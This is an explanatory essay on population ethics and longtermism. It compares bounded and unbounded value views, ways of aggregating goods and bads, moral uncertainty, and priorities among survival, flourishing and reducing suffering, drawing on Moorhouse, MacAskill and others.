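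A similar proposal is to count only the part of the universe that our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this sets people with the same values against each other. In their example, Alma and Bruno both want the highest average wellbeing among those still to come. Alma must create either one person with wellbeing 0, who will be dead by the time Bruno chooses, or one with wellbeing −1, who will live later. Bruno then creates either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6.

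If Alma creates the person at 0, Bruno ignores that past life and creates the one person at 6, which gives Alma an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Bruno compensates by creating three people at 5, which gives her an average of 3.5. So Alma creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

### Adding before or after the limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill set these problems aside and ask whether a limit on the difference humanity makes would at least make great futures easy to reach. That depends on how the view combines goods with bads. Let *g* be the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad, both measured in star systems, so that one unit of bad is as bad as one good system is good. On the simplest version, v(−*b*) = −v(*b*), so one bad system alone is worth −0.5.

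- *Separate aggregation* applies the curve to the goods and the bads and then adds the results: v(*g*) + v(−*b*).
- *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first and then applies the curve: v(*g* − *b*).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with ten units of good and one of bad to a future with five units of good and none of bad. With separate aggregation, the first is worth about 0.5 and the second 0.97. With joint aggregation, the first is worth 0.998 and is the better future, because subtracting its one unit of bad still leaves nine units of good, more than the second future's five.

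The two methods differ much more at large scales. Suppose humanity has filled 10^22 star systems with good things, and the future also contains the amounts of bad things listed in the left-hand column. In the last row, bad things replace the good things in 49% of the systems.

| Bads, in star systems | Separate aggregation | Joint aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | almost 1 |
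| 1 | 0.50 | almost 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | almost 1 |
| 49% of all systems | almost 0 | almost 1 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, one star system's worth of bads among 10^22 good star systems removes half the value of the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the world's wealth at $400 trillion. A society that rich would spend about four millionths of a cent on bad things if it spent one part in 10^22 of its wealth on them.

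At this point, another 10^22 good systems would add practically nothing, while removing the one bad system would add 0.5. Someone who adopted this view because they valued happy solar systems would have to devote nearly all their effort to removing the last traces of suffering. They would act much like someone who counts only suffering, though they would still think this future far better than an empty universe.

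Perhaps no feasible future is that free of bads, and even the best one contains a million star systems' worth. Its value on the curve would then be minuscule, but we can rescale it to 1. Rescaling hardly widens the range of mostly-great futures, because each extra system's worth of bads still halves the value. A mostly-great future could therefore contain at most a million and one systems' worth.

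### When a good future gets worse by growing

Under separate aggregation, copying a good future can make it worse. By the hedonist's figures, the rich future contains 0.0002 times as much agony as joy. Suppose each star system holds one rich future, whose joys count as one unit of good. In the right-hand column, badness has no limit, and each unit of bad subtracts 0.5.

| Copies of the rich future | Equal limits on good and bad | No limit on bad |
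|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 0.001 | −4 |

Nobody in the 50,000 copies is worse off than the people in the first ten, and the same proportion are in agony. But if badness can add up without limit, the larger civilisation is worse than extinction.

Parfit described a similar result in 1984 and called it the Absurd Conclusion. He considered the view that extra good lives add less value the more people are alive at the same time, while an extra bad life always counts just as much. Suppose one life in ten billion is bad and all the rest are excellent. This view implies that the outcome is very bad if all these people live in the same century, but very good if they are spread over ten billion centuries, even though the lives themselves are the same.

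Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that treating time and space alike doesn't solve the problem, because it could still be good that there is life on Earth but bad if many other planets had life exactly like it. Parfit's own answer was to deny that the value of good lives has an upper limit.

Another difficulty is that counting goods and bads separately requires deciding what to count, as a reader objected in the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument. Suppose 10^22 star systems are full of people with wonderful lives, and a thousandth of what they experience is bad. If we count moments, there are about 10^19 systems' worth of bads, and the future is worth almost nothing. If we count whole lives, there are no bads, because every life is good, and the future is worth almost 1. The one-in-10^22 result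 applies to a society of happy people who sometimes have toothache only if we count their toothaches separately from the rest of their lives. This seems a serious weakness, since the idea of a limit on value doesn't determine which to count.

### Raising the limit and giving bads more weight

The higher the limit, the more suffering a future can contain and still be good on this view. Let *s* be the number of good systems needed to get halfway to the limit, so that v(*x*) = 1 − 2^(−*x*/*s*).

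| Good systems needed to get halfway (*s*) | Value of common-sense utopia | Share of bads that halves the value of a full universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 10^22 |
| 1 million | 0.0000007 | 1 in 10^16 |
| 10^21 | 7 × 10^−22 | about 1 in 10 |

A limit high enough to tolerate a fair amount of suffering makes common-sense utopia nearly worthless, even though people wanted a limit so that one happy solar system could count as a great future. No value of *s* avoids this problem, because multiplying the tolerated share of bads by a million divides the value of common-sense utopia by about a million.

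Most people will also want to give bads some extra weight, and MacAskill's personal estimate of that weight is between 4 and 10. In the version where one good system gets halfway to the limit, multiplying the badness by 4 means that a universe of 10^22 good systems stops being mostly great at about 0.19 of a star system's worth of bads. With a weight of 10, the threshold falls to 0.07.

This universe can now also be worse than extinction, which takes 0.42 of a system's worth of bads at a weight of 4 and 0.15 at a weight of 10. On a linear view with a weight of 10, suffering would have to make up about 9% of everything in the future to make it worse than extinction. So even a mild priority on avoiding suffering becomes extreme when good has a low limit and we count goods and bads separately.

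### Why not subtract the bads first?

Joint aggregation avoids all this, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it probably makes great futures easy to reach. But the table shows how low its standard is. Under it, a universe where 49% of star systems are as bad as the others are good has almost the highest possible value, though many people would think something had gone terribly wrong there.

Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves object that a tiny change can greatly alter the value of the whole future. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel a million galaxies of goods. Now add one common-sense utopia around a single star. On our curve, the future's value jumps from 0, the value of extinction, to 0.5. It seems odd that one solar system could matter so much when the other two million galaxies stay the same.

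The reader who objected to separate aggregation also proposed a joint view without this jump. It multiplies average wellbeing by a number that grows with the population but has a limit. On this view, one more happy solar system barely changes the average, so it barely changes the value. If every good system scores 1 and every bad one −1, a very large future in which 25% of systems are bad has an average of 0.5. It is worth half as much as a perfect one, which is much closer to how most people would judge it.

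MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this view, and agreed that it avoids the jump. But it will still behave almost like a linear view unless it counts only the difference humanity makes. It also makes the value of adding new people depend on how well off existing people are. And because it puts no limit on how bad a world can be, it would probably give near-term extinction a very positive expected value.

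This last problem affects any view with an upper limit on value, whether or not it also limits how bad things can get. Suppose a world contains a hundred star systems of misery and nothing good, so its value is close to −1. If badness has a limit and we count good and bad separately, adding a tenth of a good system improves this world by 0.07, even if it comes with another billion systems of misery. If we count them jointly, a fifty-fifty gamble between adding a billion systems of misery and adding enough good to cancel the existing hundred would be better than leaving the world as it is, because the gamble's expected value is −0.5 rather than close to −1.

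Hardly anyone would accept these conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad a future can be, since an extra year of a bad life doesn't seem any less bad when there have already been many others. But without that limit, the worst futures can be far worse than the best are good, and a small chance of a terrible future can make extinction preferable to survival. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that extinction might not be preferable if aliens would then settle our part of the universe and do even worse.

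They conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and implausible group. They do show that an easygoing view must accept something strange. But timidity, recklessness and the one-in-10^22 result are strange too, so the oddity of joint aggregation isn't enough to show that great futures are rare.

### Views that don't fit on the scale

A weak negative utilitarian can use the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, since giving suffering extra weight only changes the values assigned to futures. Someone who accepts a lexical threshold for suffering often can't, because the scale requires continuity.

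Suppose this person ranks the bliss future first, the calm future second, and the rich future last because it contains agony. They would then prefer the calm future to any gamble between the other two, even if the chance of getting the rich future were only one in a trillion. They would still prefer guaranteed bliss to the calm future, so no gamble between bliss and rich is exactly as good to them as the calm future.

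This person can still rank every future, but the ranking doesn't say what fraction of the best future's value the calm future has.

People who count only suffering have a different problem. If *u* measures how good a future is by their standard, its place on the scale is

v(F) = (*u*(F) − *u*(extinction)) / (*u*(best) − *u*(extinction))

If extinction ends all suffering, it ties with the best feasible future, and the formula divides by zero.

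Wild animals complicate this, because extinction in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense could leave them alive. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that there are at least 10^13 wild vertebrates today. They also think it plausible that small animals have negative wellbeing on average, because so many die young. If humans vanished, this suffering could continue for hundreds of millions of years. Extinction would then be worse than a painless future, and the scale would work again.

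Suppose that without humans, wild animals would suffer 100 units. In common-sense utopia, people look after the animals, and people and animals together suffer only 5 units. If the best feasible future has no suffering, extinction is worth 0 and common-sense utopia 0.95, so even someone who thinks happiness is worthless should call it a eutopia. But if people built a thousand such utopias around other stars, total suffering would rise to 5,000 units and the value would fall to −49. If the event that killed humanity also killed every animal, there would again be no scale, because extinction would be as free of suffering as the best feasible future.

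A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* complained that "extinction" was not specific enough, because humanity could die out violently or after a billion pleasant years. MacAskill agreed that the paper should at least have used "near-term extinction". For anyone who counts only suffering, the definition also needs to cover what happens to the animals.

### Comparing value across moral theories

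Few people are certain whether value has a limit. Someone unsure might average the views, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much the result depends on the common unit chosen first, using the example of a person who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views.

| Future | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
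| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

This person has two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia is the worst.

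| View | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits on good and bad | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

By this calculation, the safety-focused option is much better, and the upside-focused one is far worse than extinction. But it treats the distance from extinction to the best future as equally important on all three views, just because the table lists the best future as 1 on each. MacAskill says in the discussion that this would be "a big mistake" and that it seems natural only because of the notation.

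The size of the universe shows a problem with setting the value of the best feasible future at 1. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe within reach was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that puts no limit on value, the best feasible future was therefore over a billion times better than previously believed. If that future is still valued at 1, anything of a fixed size falls to less than a billionth of its former value. The view would then have almost no influence on ordinary choices, just because the universe turned out to be large.

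Moorhouse and MacAskill instead compare the views in pairs and look for something each pair has in common. The view with no limits and the one with a limit only on good both count every additional bad in full, so the worst future should be equally bad on both. We therefore multiply all the numbers on the view with no limits by 10,000, which puts its worst future at −10,000 too. The two views with a limit on good give the same distance from extinction to the best future, so their numbers don't change. The safety-focused option now averages about 167 and the upside-focused one about 1,667, which reverses the result.

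Other methods fall between these. If the difference in value between the worst future and the best, or between the worst future and extinction, is the same on every view, the upside-focused option is slightly better on the figures above. Both methods depend on the size of the universe, so Moorhouse and MacAskill reject them too. Another method, which they take more seriously, gives each view the same spread of values across possible futures. On their assumptions, this makes the safety-focused option slightly better.

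The pairwise method seems better motivated than giving every best future the value 1, but it gives almost no influence to the view with limits on both good and bad, because the options differ by only 0.17 on that view and by about 5,500 and 1,000 on the other two. Beckstead and Thomas argue that the problem is general. If people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected value, anyone with even slight confidence in a reckless theory must be reckless too, because the possible stakes can always grow large enough to make up for the lack of confidence.

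One reply is that supporters of an unbounded view should want most of their influence in universes where far more value is possible than in ours, so they might agree to have little say here. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this idea but don't rely on it.

The pairwise result also depends on how confident the person is in each view. Someone who thinks the view with a limit only on good is at least five and a half times as likely to be right as the view with no limits should choose the safety-focused option again. As that limit is lowered, the view comes close to strict negative utilitarianism, on which the difference between the two options is also about 1,000. A person could therefore include suffering-focused views in the average even if they have no place on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, as long as everyone agrees on how bad the worst future would be. This doesn't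 help with a lexical threshold, because if some suffering counts as infinitely bad, even the slightest confidence in the threshold decides every choice that affects the chance of such suffering.

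## What the views recommend: survival, a better future or less suffering

Suppose a donor wants to improve the long-term future. She could pay for work that makes human extinction less likely, work that makes the future better if humanity survives, or work that prevents the worst futures. Her choice depends on what money can achieve and on how she measures value. Vinding points out that people who regard the absence of sentient life as a tragedy may want a very different future population size from people who see nothing wrong with it.

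### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill compares the first two options by splitting the value of the future into two factors. The first, S, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe, such as extinction, that leaves the future with almost no value. The second, F (for "flourishing"), is the expected value of the future if humanity does get through, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. Then

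expected value = S × F

In MacAskill's example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible value. Ending all the risk would raise S to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, which MacAskill says are close to his own views, increasing F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ending the risk.

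| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from perfecting the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures. The last row is for someone with an easygoing view, who expects most surviving futures to be great. For her, the two problems are equally large.

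Nobody can perfect the future, though, and the gap between the two factors looks smaller for small improvements. Because the factors are multiplied, raising either one by a tenth of its present value adds the same amount, 0.008, although F has far more room to grow. Whether it is easier to raise F or S by a tenth is a practical question, and MacAskill calls it the strongest objection to his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

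He does expect work on F to stay more neglected, since most people already want to avoid dying. The American government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance that all 340 million Americans die would be worth over $3 trillion to them. Few people feel comparable urgency about the gap between common-sense utopia and something better.

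The factors may also be linked. In a supplement, MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and the badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average the risk is still 20% and F is still 10%. But 95% of the preventable catastrophes are in the badly run world, where survival is worth little. Ending all the risk would then gain only 0.38% of the best feasible value instead of 2%.

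Moorhouse says that even a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could be full of real joy, though such small percentages can make ordinary good futures sound barren. A donor who funds work on survival could be helping to save every happy life anyone has yet imagined, even if those lives may be only a small fraction of what is possible.

### Whether survival is better than extinction

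MacAskill and Trammell state that they assume F is positive. If F is −10% instead, the future is worth −0.08, and ending extinction risk would lower this to −0.10, so the 2% gain becomes a 2% loss. Work on F is still good, because raising F by one percentage point adds 0.008 whether it starts above or below zero.

Two people with the same forecast can disagree about whether F is positive or negative if they weigh suffering differently. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 15% chance of the best feasible future, a 5% chance of one with as much suffering as the best has happiness, and an 80% chance of one worth nothing. If suffering and happiness count equally, F is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. If suffering has a weight of 4, the bottom of MacAskill's range, F is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05.

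Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue in detail for the claim in their title, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first consider what would happen if today's world spread through space unchanged. Wild vertebrates outnumber humans by about ten thousand to one, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth. Extrapolating from the present settles very little, because the result in their model is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a human's neurons counts as a millionth of a person by the first rule and a thousandth by the second.

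Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future people will want. That might be what we would want after careful reflection, things we don't care about, or exactly the things we consider terrible. They think the last is by far the least likely. People built factory farms to get cheap meat, not because they wanted chickens to suffer. If some future people deliberately create happy minds and hardly anyone deliberately creates miserable ones, the happiness could outweigh the suffering caused as a side effect, even if most people are indifferent, because a mind designed to be happy produces far more happiness than one designed to do a job.

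Factory farming also shows how much harm people can do without malice, so this argument holds only if deliberate kindness is large in scale as well as more common than cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that the answer would be negative on views that strongly prioritise reducing suffering, if human expansion were the only consideration.

But if humanity died out, another species on Earth might eventually build a civilisation, or aliens might settle our part of the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that we would like their values less than those of our own descendants. They add that work to prevent extinction often prevents smaller catastrophes too and helps countries cooperate. Overall, they consider such work somewhere between neutral and extremely good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

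Leaving our descendants, who may be wiser, to decide whether to settle space adds little value. People wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have settled space fairly well, and callous people wouldn't stop. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop was worth only 0.07.

Anthony DiGiovanni has criticised both their values and their forecast. If enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, then a world of blissful people is worse than some world where a larger number of people live in constant agony and enough others have lives barely worth living. DiGiovanni thinks this makes it reasonable to hold that happiness can't make up for extreme suffering. Anyone who holds that view has the same reason as Crisp's pessimist to doubt that a vast human future would be good.

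His other main argument, which should trouble fun theorists more, is that a good future may need many things at once, while minds in pain are enough to make one terrible. Suppose a future contains great pleasure but no real friendship or discovery. A hedonist might value its joys at 0.80 and its suffering at −0.05, for a total of 0.75. A fun theorist might value the same joys at only 0.02 and the suffering still at −0.05, for a total of −0.03. So if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, we have reason to improve the future, but also to doubt that the average future in which we survive is better than none.

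DiGiovanni adds that the argument about other civilisations holds only if their expansion would be sufficiently worse than ours. If there is a 40% chance that another civilisation would settle our part of space, a person who thinks human expansion is bad should prefer it only if the other civilisation's expansion would be more than 2.5 times as bad (1/0.4). Latecomers would also reach fewer galaxies, which limits the harm they could do.

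He doesn't conclude that anyone should bring extinction closer. The practical replies to the world-destruction argument apply here too, and he adds that trying to cause extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and could lead to lesser disasters. He advises working on something other than extinction risk.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that we may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future is good on balance. In its analysis, a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than supporting certain global health charities.

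Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may not have an expected value. In some probability distributions, extreme results are so common that the average of repeated draws never settles on a number. If the value of the future follows such a distribution, people who simply add up value and maximise its expectation can't say that any real option is better than any other. Wilkinson thinks the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution, but that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can still rank the options. Without such an extension, S × F could not rank them.

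Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the sign of F. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that extinction would kill billions of people who are already alive, which is terrible even if the absence of later generations is no loss. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, discusses theorists who think humanity's existence is valuable for its own sake. Work against pandemics or nuclear war also protects people from disasters that would leave most of humanity alive.

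### Preventing the worst futures first

People who put s-risks first often do so because they give suffering more weight than happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much as equally intense happiness, lowering the chance of a terrible future by one percentage point does as much good as raising the chance of an equally intense wonderful one by ten. People who accept a lexical threshold, or who think happiness adds nothing, don't need this calculation, because they think no amount of joy can justify leaving a risk of extreme suffering in place.

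MacAskill takes s-risks seriously but suspects that work on the upside should usually come first, though he is "far from certain". He gives suffering only somewhat more weight than happiness, and he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create something bad. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that many people who have worked on them have concluded that they are clueless about the effects of their work.

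MacAskill's first two reasons can be tested using the earlier forecast. Turning every terrible future into one worth nothing would gain 0.05 times the weight given to suffering, or 0.20 at a weight of 4 and 0.50 at a weight of 10. Turning every worthless future into the best feasible one would gain 0.80, so his ranking holds across his range of weights. But if terrible futures had a 10% chance and worthless ones 75%, the ranking would reverse at a weight of 10, because the first change would gain 1.00 and the second 0.75.

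In this example, F is negative at every weight in his range, so someone could accept his case for working on the upside and still have to reject the assumption that survival is good. His forecast may include far fewer terrible futures than the example does, but he would need to argue for that.

His point about difficulty also applies to aiming for the best futures. MacAskill thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, which makes them hard to aim for. Agony is easier to recognise, but recognising it doesn't tell us how to prevent it. A well-meant attempt to give an AI human values could produce a near miss that causes suffering. Neither side has shown that its preferred work is more reliable.

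### Acting without knowing the long-term effects

Vinding doubts that we are completely clueless about the long term, but he has considered what people who want to reduce suffering should do if we are. In *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, he imagines someone who is 95% confident that all consequences matter equally, however distant, and 5% confident in a view that counts only the consequences we can realistically foresee. If she can't tell whether any action is good or bad overall under the first view, she can't use it to decide what to do. She can still use the second, and nothing in the first counts against doing so.

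On such a view, how far ahead we should look depends on what we can foresee. In one of Vinding's simple models, where later effects are discounted and the population grows steadily, 99% of the value we can influence falls within the next 700 years. In another, where civilisation expands through space, almost all of it falls within 10,000 years.

Vinding, in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness*, adds a reason to reduce suffering that doesn't rest on consequences alone. A compassionate general would stop his soldiers from torturing prisoners even if he couldn't tell what this would lead to in a million years. A compassionate person can also take numbers into account. Someone who can save either ten chickens or a thousand from being boiled alive would show more compassion by saving the thousand.

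This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ignorance of the far future makes it pointless to help. But it supports reducing foreseeable suffering much more than it supports reducing s-risks in distant galaxies, where our foresight is poorest. A classical utilitarian could use the same argument to make people happier this century. A donor who accepts it might well give to a charity with a strong record. *Axiological Cluelessness* leads to a similar choice for different reasons.

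### What nearly everyone has reason to want

A fun theorist, a hedonist and someone who counts only suffering would build very different worlds, but each has reason to fear lock-in, in which somebody else makes an early decision about the future that later generations can't undo. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to create it. A fun theorist could share that fear because the result might resemble the bliss future, and a hedonist could share it because the AIs might feel nothing.

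Forethought argues that seeking power is usually a poor plan, even for someone sure of her own values. If she starts with a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold over her lifetime, she still holds only one ten-millionth. She can probably do more good by helping to improve a world where many people could come to share good values, since even a small improvement there affects far more of the future.

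The camps can also agree that if existing digital minds can suffer, owning them as property and ignoring how they feel could be a disaster. The camps would still disagree about whether to create more.

MacAskill (2026) has tried to turn this sort of agreement into a goal. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he proposes that humanity aim for "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this approach to that of a teenager who gets a good education before she knows what career she wants, and to that of lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around. His provisional list of viatopia's features includes wealth, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win.

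More precisely, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This leaves room for serious risks. If the best feasible future is worth 1, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 1% chance of a future worth −10 would barely qualify, with an expected value of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. For views on which futures can't be given numerical values, MacAskill suggests requiring a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. That version should appeal more to people who worry about s-risks, though those who count only suffering may object to keeping many options open. They would prefer to rule out some options permanently, such as creating minds designed to suffer.

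MacAskill contrasts viatopia with choosing an ideal society in advance and solving urgent problems one at a time. He thinks that past utopias show how badly people judge ideals, and that solving problems one at a time gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, also thinks averting catastrophe is not enough, but calls for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope.

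In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who can't describe utopia should be any better at describing viatopia, and noted that the essay never mentions concentrated power. Wei Dai objected that people disagree about which arguments are better, so they can't easily design a society where the better ones win. Another commenter asked when viatopia would recommend anything different from solving today's problems. These are fair objections to the list, which is still vague. But the approach has some advantage over designing a utopia, because people can more easily agree that nobody should seize control of the future than agree on what to do with a galaxy.

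A reader raised a similar question with Moorhouse, asking why anyone should aim for a narrow target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving the society they have. Moorhouse replied that he hopes the two approaches lead to much the same actions, and gave preventing concentrated power as an example.

### Trade between fun-seekers and suffering-reducers

People who never agree about value can still make deals. Forethought imagines that most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians want as many good lives as possible. If the utilitarians get all the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share resources. Hedonists who want bliss and others who want wisdom might build one society whose people have both.

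Suppose fun-seekers and suffering-reducers each control 500 galaxies. The fun-seekers settle all of theirs, and each settled galaxy contains one unit of fun and one unit of severe suffering. They regret the suffering but won't spend resources to prevent it. The suffering-reducers leave their own galaxies empty. Suppose also that preventing 99% of the suffering in a galaxy takes a tenth of its resources. The suffering-reducers could offer the fun-seekers all their galaxies in return for a promise to prevent that much suffering in every galaxy.

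| | Fun | Severe suffering |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 500 | 500 |
| Deal | 900 | 10 |

Both groups prefer the deal. The fun-seekers get almost twice as much fun, and the suffering-reducers prevent 98% of the suffering, even though they let the fun-seekers fill twice as many galaxies. Even someone who thinks no joy can make up for agony should accept the deal if the only alternative is the outcome in the first row.

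Fun-seekers and suffering-reducers can trade because they care about different things. Two groups with similar values may have less to offer each other. For example, if two groups of hedonists value different kinds of pleasure, any galaxy one group gains is lost to the other.

Deals also need trust and a reasonable spread of power. A fun-seeker who takes the galaxies and then ignores the suffering would leave the suffering-reducers worse off than before. Forethought expects advanced AI could make contracts that nobody can break. But a dictator with no interest in preventing suffering would not need a contract, and a majority could ban whatever a minority values most.

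Threats are a greater danger. Suppose a third group controls one galaxy and cares about neither fun nor suffering. It demands 200 galaxies from the other two groups and threatens to fill its own galaxy with minds designed for agony, which would produce 1,000 units of suffering. If the others refuse and the group carries out the threat, total suffering rises to 1,010, about twice what it would have been without any deal. If they hand over the galaxies, fun falls from 900 to 720, and other groups learn that threats work.

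People who care most about suffering are the easiest to threaten in this way, because anyone who can cause suffering can use that to pressure them. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires large sacrifices, but isn't sure that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped them, or that such a system would last. There is little public research on how to design one, partly because writing about threats could help people make them.
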